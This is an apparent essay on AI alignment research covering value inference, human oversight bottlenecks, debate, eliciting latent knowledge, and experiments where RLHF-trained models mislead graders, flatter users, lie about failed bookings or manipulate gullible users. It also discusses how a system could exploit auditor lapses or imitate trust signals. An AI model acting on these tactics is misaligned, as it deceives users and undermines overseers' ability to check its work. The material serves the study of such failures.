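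Occam's razor, the principle that scientists use to choose the simplest of the theories that fit their data, does not rule out the Maria who always chooses wrongly. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behavior, and the three in the table need hardly any more. If the shortest program for Maria's behavior took a million bits, adding that she wants nothing, or that she wants exactly what she does, might take a few dozen more. Reversing both the planner and the reward function takes little more than two minus signs. The explanation that most people would accept is therefore about as simple as its opposite, and an AI that settled on the opposite would work against her in everything.

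Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation of human behavior is more complicated than the empty ones, because it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large they are. An explanation on which people want whatever they do has no mistakes to describe. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account of this bias would have to explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

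### Replies to the result

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the sensible explanation is more complicated, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a conjecture. If people act by combining wants with flawed planning, describing both might be the shortest way to reproduce their behavior. Few physicists would accept a similar argument about their own field. Someone could write every event in history into the initial conditions of the universe and need no laws of physics, but physicists still expect simplicity to help them find the laws. This objection works fairly well against the explanation by habit, but less well against the reversed explanation, because the difference in length is so small that it may depend on the programming language.

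Another reply is that people solve this problem every day: they judge what others want and where others go wrong, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share assumptions that do not come from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few will be enough. In Maria's case, the assumption that people usually choose food they like rules out the second explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an anonymous conference submission with a promising method, which starts by assuming noisy rationality and then adjusts the planner to fit someone who makes systematic errors.

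Examining how a person reaches a decision might also help reveal what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money and judge from the cards that her hand is better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and judge from his confidence that his hand is better. These goals are opposites, but inspecting a program that played as Alice would reveal which information it used. This works only if the observer knows what the parts of the program represent, and nobody has labeled the parts of a brain in this way.

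Errors can even make behavior more informative. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of someone near a hole, with rewards of different sizes in two directions. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so her choice doesn't reveal which one she values more. An optimist heads for the larger reward despite the risk, but only an observer who knows she is an optimist can infer her preference from that choice.

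All but the first of these replies give the AI some account of how people decide, so they support the second premise for this kind of research. They also make it harder to separate knowing what people want from knowing their mistakes, because a system can't infer values from behavior without first making assumptions about those mistakes. Those assumptions can be general, though. Knowing that people procrastinate helps an AI interpret the missed dental appointments, and this doesn't require knowing how any particular reviewer reads a safety report.

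An AI that only predicts people doesn't need to solve this problem, because all three explanations of Maria make the same prediction. *Preferences as an instinctive stance*, a follow-up to the Occam's razor paper, likewise distinguishes describing people to predict them from describing them to satisfy their preferences. A system could therefore predict its overseers very accurately without any model of what they want.

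### When learning values leads to manipulation

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann show how an AI that tries to satisfy people's preferences might end up changing them. Suppose an AI can leave a man alone or show him an ad that makes him buy gadgets. It is 99% sure that he wants to save money, and allows a 1% chance that someone who has seen the ad really wants gadgets. With made-up numbers, leaving him alone is worth 10. Showing him the ad is worth 9 if he wants savings and 200 if he wants gadgets, because gadgets are so easy to supply. The expected value of showing it is 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 200 = 10.91, so the AI shows the ad, even though it isn't trying to deceive him.

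The same framework can be used to recognize manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann define an AI as overriding a person's preferences when it puts them in a situation where their own behavior serves those preferences badly. This definition would distinguish manipulative ads, which override preferences, from informative ones. Applying it requires knowing what the person wants and where they err, and that knowledge would also be useful to a manipulator. The definition is also too broad, since it counts an AI as overriding someone's preferences if it merely fails to make them perfectly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their framework does not yet include self-determination. They write that without it, a robot that served an irrational person's preferences best would take control away from that person.

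### Five bottlenecks in human supervision

For automated alignment research, the errors that matter most are those of the people who supervise AI systems. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made them the subject of a research program in 2026. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out that human judgments enter at every stage, from choosing training data to overseeing finished systems, and argue that researchers have hardly studied the psychology of these judgments. They list five bottlenecks and call on the cognitive and social sciences for help. An AI could do some of the same research, and it would need to know different things about overseers for each bottleneck.

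The first bottleneck is that human judgment is biased and depends on context. An irrelevant third option can change which of two answers people prefer, as Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues note in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal. To correct ratings for such effects, an AI must know their direction and size in a typical rater. In its research agenda *Cognitive Science*, UK AISI asks whether it would help to give less weight to raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. Weighting raters this way requires a record of each rater's judgments. The research would then produce a model of particular overseers, though possibly with only a single number per person.

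Values are contested and differ between people and cultures, so most of what an AI must know about them concerns the public. They may also change as people talk to AI systems. The overseers matter mainly because they may be unrepresentative. But if two raters disagree about an answer on assisted dying, their ratings alone don't show whether they have different values or one of them misread the answer.

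Auditors who look for rare failures have limited attention and can review only so many cases. UK AISI expects nearly all the cases an auditor sees to be harmless, which makes it hard to stay alert. General facts about attention might be enough to design better shifts, but a system that decided which cases to show each auditor, and when, would do better with a record of when that auditor misses failures. A misaligned system could use the same record to misbehave when the auditor is likely to miss it.

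Overseers' limited ability to reason about counterfactuals matters because judging a decision means imagining what would have happened otherwise. An AI could work out the alternatives mostly from knowledge of the world, but it would have to choose which ones to show, since nobody can consider them all. The most useful are those the overseer would not have thought of, so the AI would have to predict what a typical overseer would think of.

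Finally, overseers may lack the expertise to verify an answer. In its agenda, UK AISI gives the example of judges who can't tell from reading code whether it will run. Non-experts can still get some idea of whether to trust an expert from tone, confidence and crispness, and UK AISI asks whether similar signals exist for AI systems. An AI that discovered which signals people rely on would also know which ones to imitate.

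### Predicting when the overseer is right

One way to ease the last bottleneck is to have AI systems judge some cases and people judge others. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues describe combining human and AI ratings by predicting which is likely to be better in each case. Those predictions are a model of human error, and the research depends on their accuracy.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such predictions could help. The researchers collected 35,613 judgments from 416 paid online raters on 3,957 questions, including whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was being deceptive. The most common answer among three raters was right 62.5% of the time, and an AI model was right 65.3% of the time. On 12.7% of questions, the raters' most common answer was right and the AI's was wrong. A perfect rule for choosing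 between them would therefore have been right 78.0% of the time (65.3% + 12.7%).

The rules that Shi and colleagues tested, which relied mainly on the confidence of the people and the AI, got almost none of this benefit. Even when the researchers picked the best rule for each of 260 setups after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Helping the raters directly didn't reliably work either. When an AI offered up to three possible answers with reasons, raters' accuracy on questions that the AI model got wrong was 20.6%, compared with 36.7% without help. Overall accuracy was similar, at 61.7% with help and 62.5% without. These are comparisons between groups of judgments, so they don't prove that the help caused the difference.

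If the help did cause it, people became more likely to share the AI's mistakes without anyone trying to mislead them. The routing results suggest that predicting overseers' errors case by case is valuable but difficult with these simple signals. An AI that learned to do it well could send each question to whoever would answer it best, and could also predict which of its own errors people were likely to miss. It could do both with a model of the typical rater, since the answers came from a vote among three people.

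### Debate before a human judge

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) proposes using AI to help oversee very capable systems, instead of relying purely on human overseers. One well-known way to do this is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems defend opposing answers to a question and criticize each other's arguments, and a human judge picks the winner. If one debater claims that a 300-page report contains no sign of fraud, the other can win by pointing to one suspicious invoice, so the judge doesn't have to read the report. In the strictest version, the judge has to decide only one small part of the disagreement.

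Debate deliberately uses the grading route, because training would reward the debater that convinces the judge. It relies on the assumption that lying is harder than telling the truth when an opponent gains by exposing the lie.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate using science-fiction stories about 7,000 tokens long. The debaters could read the story, but the judges could not. Each question had one right answer and one plausible wrong one, and each debater defended the answer it was given. They argued for three rounds, with at most 150 words per turn. They could quote the story, and a tool marked each quotation that matched the text so that judges knew which to trust. The study compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argued for an answer that was wrong half the time while the judge asked questions.

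Khan and colleagues collected 953 judgments on 47 questions from human judges they had trained and selected from an initial group of 30. These judges were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. Language model judges scored 48%, 54% and 76% in the same conditions. Judges who could question the debaters did no better than those who only read the transcript.

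Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive without retraining them. A debater wrote up to 16 versions of an argument, and another language model, which had not read the story, picked the one most likely to convince a judge. Debaters had higher ratings on the Elo scale, which is borrowed from chess, when they defended the right answer. This advantage grew as they became more persuasive overall, so judges became more accurate. Judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, because persuasion helped consultants more when they were wrong.

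This is some of the best evidence that an AI's skill at persuading its judge doesn't necessarily make oversight worse. The same kind of optimization misled judges who heard one side and helped those who heard two. But Khan and colleagues found this trend with language models as judges. They didn't test it with people, who judged only highly persuasive debaters. The debaters' only advantage was having read the story, and they had already had training that encourages honesty. Without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could have invented a different plot. Alignment research often has no equivalent of the story to quote from, for instance when two debaters disagree about how a future system will behave.

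### Later debate experiments

According to UK AISI, earlier human studies found that dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous wording or obfuscated arguments whose flaws were very hard to find. In 2025, theorists proposed a protocol called prover-estimator debate and worked out when it could avoid the problem of obfuscated arguments. The agenda lists testing this protocol as work still to be done, and suggests using human participants.

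Experiments on debate in 2026 gave mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate (p = 0.028), while weaker AI judges did not improve. The paper also claims that the benefit for humans carried over to related subtopics, where accuracy went from 50.6% to 58.4%, but with a p-value of 1.0 that comparison is no evidence of an effect. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports better results for weak judges. Its judges could see the whole task and the proposed answer, on problems such as coding. This may explain some of the difference, because a judge who can inspect the answer can check whether a criticism is true.

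Other work casts doubt on whether truth has an advantage in persuading people. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tested whether rhetorical strategies can give one side an advantage with human judges when the correct answer is known, and its title suggests that they can. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that arguing for the truth helped language models less than it helped human persuaders. When people were unsure of an answer, language models were as persuasive when arguing for false claims as for true ones.

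Even honest debates might not lead to a sound conclusion when their results are combined. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that debate would work for the hardest parts of alignment research, because it has no good way to combine pieces of evidence that share the same errors.

### A typical judge or a particular overseer

Debaters seem to need only a model of a typical judge to become persuasive. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, the model that chose the most convincing arguments had no record of any individual. The improvement also held with language-model judges whose preferences were not used to choose the arguments. Rhetoric that exploits common biases doesn't require knowing the individual. This is evidence against the third premise as stated, though the debaters could still do harm.

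Knowing the particular judge could still help a debater. False claims were less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth, so a debater that knew which judges were unsure would know when lying was most likely to work. It could learn this without prior information about the judges, because a judge who asks questions during a debate reveals what she doesn't understand, and both debaters can adapt to her. If the same dozen specialists judged thousands of debates, training on their verdicts could also teach the debaters about those specialists, even though the protocol doesn't require it.

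An AI that does research on debate, unlike one that takes part, could try many protocols on human judges, using questions with known answers, and keep those that make the judges most accurate. The accuracy score would replace much of the knowledge of people that the AI would otherwise need, as a score did for the agents in Anthropic's August experiment. But experiments with people are slow. The final test by Khan and colleagues took four weeks, after five weeks of preparation. An AI comparing thousands of protocols would therefore have a strong reason to simulate the judges. *Can we trust the judge?* proposes adding methods from cognitive science to tests of debate to model the human judge. The simulation would have to reproduce people's mistakes as well as their good judgment, because a protocol that works only for a judge who never errs would not help human overseers.

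## Answering as the overseer would in Eliciting Latent Knowledge

An AI can also end up simulating the people who judge it when nobody wants it to. ARC's report *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is the clearest theoretical account of how grading might lead to this. Its example is a system that guards a diamond, a job that has nothing to do with alignment research or human psychology.

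### The diamond and the reporter

The diamond sits in a vault full of sensors and machinery. People can watch it through a camera, but the machinery is too complicated for them, so an AI operates it. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage people would approve of.

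The search can go wrong without any intent to deceive. The footage looks equally good whether the diamond is safe, a replica has taken its place, or someone has put a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict the footage correctly, the predictor must account for the replica or the picture, and in that sense it knows what happened. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues don't want people to be in an arms race with their own security system. They would rather get the AI to report what it knows, a problem they call eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

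The first approach in Eliciting Latent Knowledge is to add a reporter, a second output that answers questions in plain language and can use everything the predictor has computed. People can't correctly label scenes that fool them, so developers train the reporter on scenes where people are sure what happened. For example, these scenes might come from a weak AI that operates the vault and tampers with the camera only in obvious ways. The developers hope that a reporter that learns to answer the easy questions correctly will also answer the hard ones honestly.

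### Two reporters with the same score

This training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator finds the relevant facts in the predictor and puts them into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. A human simulator works out what a person who saw the footage and the actions would believe, and answers accordingly.

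Suppose the training set contains 1,000 scenes, and in each one people correctly judge whether the diamond is still in the vault.

| Scene | What happened | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 training scenes | The diamond is safe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 300 training scenes | A thief takes it in plain view | No | No | No |
| A new scene | A thief takes it after tampering with the camera | None, but a viewer would say yes | No | Yes |

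Both reporters match all 1,000 labels, so the training data can't show which one the developers have. Adding the new scene to the data would make this worse, because a person would label it "yes" and training would then reward the simulator. Ordinary labeling mistakes also favor the simulator. If labelers had missed thefts in 10 of the 1,000 scenes, the simulator would still match every label, but the translator would match only 990.

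The case supports the third premise of the argument about automated alignment research, that the AI will have a model of its overseers, though here the AI develops that model because overseers grade its answers. Asked whether a safety study has a flaw, a human simulator would answer based on whether reviewers would find one.

The case does not show that good work requires a model of the overseer. The direct translator does the job better, and it has to represent what people mean by "in the vault" but not what footage convinces them.

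### Why the simulator might be easier to learn

Christiano and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which one player proposes a training method and the other looks for a plausible case where it fails. One such case is enough to reject the method, so their counterexamples show that a method could fail but not how often it would. They don't claim that training would produce the simulator.

One proposal is to penalize complicated reporters, which favors the translator only when it is simpler than the simulator. This should be true for a simple predictor, because a simulator has to contain a whole model of how people interpret what they see, whereas a translator only has to specify where a few human concepts appear in the predictor. As the predictor grows, the simulator stays the same size because its size depends on how people think, but the translator can become more complex. If the predictor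 represents the world as atoms or fields instead of solid objects, translating its concepts into "diamond" takes more work. With made-up numbers, the simulator might always need 100 units of complexity, while the translator needs 20 for a simple predictor and 200 for a very capable one. The penalty would then select the translator for the simple predictor and the simulator for the capable one.

Another proposal is to get better labels by having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the footage. Suppose a person could think of 100 vulnerabilities in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer happens to check numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. A reporter that simulates the observer would make the same mistake, but the translator would answer correctly.

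However, a better simulator would also answer correctly. It could simulate an observer who checks all 100 vulnerabilities, and match the operator's labels without reporting the predictor's latent knowledge. It would fail only when an attack depended on something no person understands, such as an obscure fact about transistors. Such attacks are the main reason to want an honest reporter.

Christiano and colleagues then suppose that AI assistants do research for the operator and explain what they find. The operator could label more scenes correctly, but a simulator of the better-informed operator would match those labels too. Explaining everything the predictor has learned might also take far more computing power than training the predictor. They compare this to protein folding, where a system that explains why a protein takes its shape could need much more computing power to train than one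 that only predicts the shape.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe the simpler idea of rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. A translator's answers would vary more because it distinguishes the diamond from a perfect replica, while a simulator gives the same answer for both. But a dishonest reporter could earn this reward by varying its answers at random. Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that ELK has a solution that works even in the worst case.

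### Hiding people from the system

In June 2021, about six months before the report, Christiano considered withholding information that the simulator needs. His post *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* uses "instrumental policy" to mean predicting what a person would say, or more generally gaming the training objective. Developers would avoid giving the AI much information about what people are like, or hide some details of how they train it. In the report's terms, the predictor would have to lack this information, because the reporter can use whatever the predictor has learned.

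A reporter might learn to answer as the overseer would because simulating a person is easy to learn for a system that already predicts people. If the predictor models a guard who walks through the vault, training only has to connect that model to the reporter's answers. Without such a model, the reporter would have to build one from scratch, but would already have access to the facts about the diamond. Honest answers could then be easier to learn.

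Christiano expected information about people to leak in anyway. People made almost everything in a vault, and these objects reveal how people reason and which concepts come naturally to them. The AI could reuse what it learned from these objects to predict answers, and might end up somewhere between honest reporting and simulation. He thought moderate leakage might be acceptable, but it would make him quite uncomfortable.

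The 1,000 training labels also show which footage satisfies people, and Christiano thought that training on such questions would already give the AI enough information to infer how people model the world. The AI could then use that to interpret each new scene as a person would. Developers can't hide the labels from the reporter, because it learns from them. This makes the grading route harder to block than the subject-matter route, since a system that never encounters people as a subject still receives their labels.

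His broader worry was "security through obscurity", meaning that the method's safety would depend on hiding a fixed set of facts from a system that keeps getting better at working things out. He would have preferred to add other AI systems to the training process, so that the process became harder to predict as the technology improved.

It would also be hard to check whether the hiding had worked. A comment below the post considers training a second system to extract facts about people from the first one's internal states. If the second system already contains those facts, its success wouldn't show that the first one contains them too. If developers give the second system little time or computing power to learn them, the first might store the facts in a form that the second can't detect.

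Christiano called the idea of hiding information from an AI closely related to Kumar and Garrabrant's "Thoughts on Human Models", although they mainly wanted to preserve an independent audit and he wanted honest answers. He preferred methods that would work even if an AI modeled people and its own training well. Hiding information did defeat his specific arguments for why honesty would be hard to learn. He might return to it if everything else failed, but he was "not nearly that desperate yet".

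### Do graded models report what they know?

To test these ideas, experimenters need questions where they know the truth and the grader gets it wrong. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two small language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. In many of their 814 training runs, another language model awarded the points without seeing an answer key.

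One judge, at its strictest setting, rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states. It rated "Rome" 96% likely to be right for the Roman Republic, but accepted only answers it rated above 98%. After training with this judge, Meta's model Llama-3.1-8B said "I don't know" for 98% of the 187 other former-state capitals it had known, including Rome for the Roman Empire. When Yue and Vance prevented it from using those words, it gave the right capital for 94% of the ones it had refused, so it had kept the knowledge but stopped reporting it. In a separate test with a more lenient grader, they changed only the verdicts on the 12 training answers. Llama refused 5% of the new capitals when the grader accepted all 12 answers, and 90% when it rejected them all.

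This is good evidence that grading can make what a model reports differ from what it knows, but Llama had not learned to simulate its judge. An accurate simulator would have given the answers the judge would accept, whereas Llama refused to give 62% to 95% of those about former states, depending on the judge. It had apparently learned a crude rule to avoid all such questions. When a lenient judge rewarded an isolated wrong answer, Llama memorized it for that question, but almost nothing carried over to new ones. A model can therefore pick up a grader's blind spot without learning to predict the grader in detail.

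Trained models can also become more accurate than their graders. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives the example of a model with 60% accuracy that learns from a teacher with 70% accuracy and reaches 75%, and attributes the gain to differences in the two models' knowledge. A perfect simulator of the teacher would have reached only 70%. Not all of the teacher's errors disappear, however. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, point out that a model is more likely to learn a systematic error, such as a grader's preference for agreement, because a simple rule accounts for so much of the reward.

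Harris and colleagues tried to use a model's representation of its grader. In a small experiment, a language model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, and agreeing with it earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how suggestible the grader was. The researchers included the grader's suggestibility in the prompt during training, then told the trained model that its grader wasn't suggestible at all. It agreed with wrong answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% after the same training without the suggestibility information. The method worked well in six of nine runs and failed in the other three.

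So a model of the grader can make answers more honest if developers can ask for a stricter grader than the one they had. But the untrained model already made this error 47.4% of the time, so the biased reward did not create the problem. The approach also resembles the simulator that checks all 100 vulnerabilities. Any model can add one-digit numbers, but imagining a stricter person might not help with an attack that no person understands.

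Another option is to train without a grader. Yue and Vance rewarded a model for giving the answer that most of its own samples agreed on before training, and for saying "I don't know" when the samples disagreed. On new questions this worked about as well as training with the answer key, and the models said "I don't know" for only 9% to 11% of the former-state capitals they knew. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) also reports matching or exceeding human supervision on a variety of tasks without human labels, though it notes that earlier methods of this kind often failed to find a model's knowledge. Agreement among a model's answers doesn't rule out a human simulator, which could give the same mistaken human answer every time.

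The same difficulty applies to asking models about their beliefs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) estimated a model's beliefs from many of its responses and compared the estimate with the model's answer to a single direct question about probability. For the best models, the direct answer captured over 90% of the estimate's predictive performance, and for weak models it captured significantly less. Capable models were therefore fairly consistent, but a model that was good at simulating its overseer would also be consistent.

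### Reading the answer from inside

Looking inside a model avoids relying on its answers alone. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), researchers trained models to make systematic errors in certain contexts, such as when the name "Bob" appeared. They used probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to look for the right answer. According to a summary in *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026), probes in the middle layers often found knowledge that didn't depend on what the model said.

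Recovering hidden knowledge doesn't always require looking inside the model. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact, such as the user being a woman, while denying that they knew it. The most effective way to recover the fact was to write the beginning of the model's reply and let it continue. In *Split Personality Training* (2026), an "honest persona" that researchers had trained into a model detected the model's hidden reward hacks with 96% accuracy, though according to the paper, shortcuts in the training data probably helped. Researchers created the concealment in these experiments, so the results show that people can sometimes recover hidden knowledge, but they don't show that ordinary grading leads models to hide it.

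The closest thing to the reporter is an activation oracle, a language model that answers plain-language questions about another model's internal activity. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes training one partly on questions with known answers and partly on predicting the text around an activation, which requires no human judge. The oracles' answers are not yet very dependable. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a finding that about half of an oracle's free-text answers are too generic to check, and *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

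Even a probe that appears to detect truth may be detecting what people believe. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that such probes probably capture the overlap between widely accepted beliefs and facts, since language models learn largely by imitating human text. When people are right about a statement, detecting belief and detecting truth give the same answer, just as the two reporters did on the 1,000 training scenes. Historical errors make a better test because the two answers differ. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained a probe to distinguish falsehoods that people of a certain era believed from falsehoods they didn't. The direction it found in the model's internal activity was almost unrelated to the direction the truth probe used. The model apparently kept what people had believed separate from what was true, which a direct translator would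 need. However, the truth probe may have been measuring how likely a statement sounds.

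## Models that learned to mislead the people who grade them

A model can win approval it hasn't earned without becoming a human simulator. It may only need to learn a few things that graders tend to accept. In 2024 two teams trained language models on approval and measured what the models learned. Most of the models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters. Later work has tested the same effects in products with millions of users.

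### How approval becomes a training signal

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, which isn't the same as answering a question. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 405B continued a line about who was president of the United States in 2006 with what reads like a news item about President Bush signing an order. To turn such a model into an assistant, developers usually fine-tune it on good answers and then use RLHF, which involves a second network, called the reward model, that learns to predict people's preferences. In the usual version, if one output scores 1 point higher than another, the reward model predicts that people will prefer it with probability 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 73%. RLHF also penalizes the model being trained for moving too far from its earlier behavior.

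*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards: whether an output is correct, whether a person with limited time judges it correct, and the automatic score that stands in for that person during training. The automatic score tends to share people's blind spots, so a model that exploits it may also fool people, even though it never encounters them in training.

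### Approval without accuracy

Wen and colleagues used two tasks with known right answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program on their own test inputs. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

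For the reading task, one reward model imitated people's verdicts on similar arguments, and another learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
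| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

RLHF barely changed how often the models were right. In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance after RLHF. They were trying at least as hard as before, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both times and spent slightly longer on the programs after RLHF (558 seconds, up from 540).

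The model had to learn little about people to mislead evaluators on the programming task. Evaluators in a pilot had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two simplest of its problem's tests. Each problem had 34 tests on average. No person graded anything during this training, but the model learned to write wrong programs that passed the three to five tests evaluators later wrote. One such program passed 26.8% of the full set, while the earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their tests.

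Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict the evaluators' tests. A simpler explanation is that people in a hurry test simple inputs, and a program that handles two simple inputs will often handle others.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy rose and the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved increased much less. This suggests that the flawed reward was responsible, not reinforcement learning in general. The reading result has a possible weakness that the programming result doesn't, because the paper's summary of its training data lists the question and answers as the model's input but not the passage. If the model couldn't read the passage, it could have improved little except its argument.

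Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs with a probe. The method had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on these programs. Detectors tested on deception that researchers planted may therefore miss deception that ordinary training produces.

### Two users in a hundred

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied training in which users are the graders. Language models played the users, prompted to react as people would and rate each reply from 1 to 10. Training treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. The main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, already had safety training, but when all the users rewarded bad behavior, it learned within a few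 rounds to encourage harmful habits and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded.

Real users differ, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy conversations with a mix of users. The model could see notes that described some users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were easily influenced, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while behaving appropriately with the rest. This earned the most reward because giving everyone the same kind of advice would have displeased one group or the other.

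The model treated graders according to how they would react, but a follow-up experiment suggests that this didn't require an overseer model. In that experiment, the notes gave users' favorite colors instead of mentioning gullibility. The easily influenced half of the users liked red, and the other half liked blue. The model learned the harmful behavior faster than it had from the notes about gullibility. Because a favorite color has nothing to do with a person's judgment, the model needed only to learn which color went with which kind of feedback.

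In another version, the two groups began with identical messages and notes, so the model had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with easily influenced users and 20% of conversations with the other group. It could learn something about its graders from talking to them, but it often misjudged them.

The usual precautions worked poorly. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce harmful behavior in the therapy conversations, even when they made up to 75% of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the data helped in some settings. But in the booking setting, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began steering users away from booking at all, which is harder to detect. On standard tests of flattery and toxicity, the model trained with users of whom 2% were easily influenced scored no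 differently from the original.

Because the users were simulated, the experiments don't show how often this would happen in practice. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the setup were unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always failed. They also point out that a model usually has no information about the individual paid grader who will judge it, so it can use only tactics that work on graders in general. An AI research assistant's situation could be closer to the one in the experiments. If it works with the same few researchers for months and keeps notes on them, it has the information it would need to treat each of them differently.

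### Knowing the truth and reporting it

A model might mislead people because training has confused it about the facts. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with a shopping assistant that had product information its customers couldn't see. After RLHF for customer satisfaction, the assistant claimed more often that a product had the desired feature. The rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9% when its information showed the product lacked the feature, and from 20.9% to 84.5% when its information didn't mention it.

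Liang and colleagues also estimated what the model believed from the probabilities it assigned to multiple-choice answers. These beliefs deteriorated much less than its claims to customers did. Much as in Yue and Vance's experiments with strict graders, the model seemed to keep the knowledge but stop reporting it. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a multiple-choice answer is also an output of the model, but it suggests that better knowledge wouldn't have made this assistant honest with customers.

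### The GPT-4o update

The problem appeared in ChatGPT in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, then one of its main models. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it can favor agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but in OpenAI's early assessment, together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. In its first statement, quoted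 in the OpenAI forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those OpenAI used to decide on a release measured flattery. The small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, though some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. User approval had helped train the model and then helped justify its release, so the trial with users wasn't the independent audit that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted.

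OpenAI didn't publish figures that isolate the effect of the thumbs-up signal, but Meta reported a more controlled comparison the same year. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies from Meta's chatbot would receive a heart emoji. About one reply in 1,000 did. They then gave this prediction different weights in training and tested the resulting models on real users. The version with the highest weight received 28% more hearts, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%.

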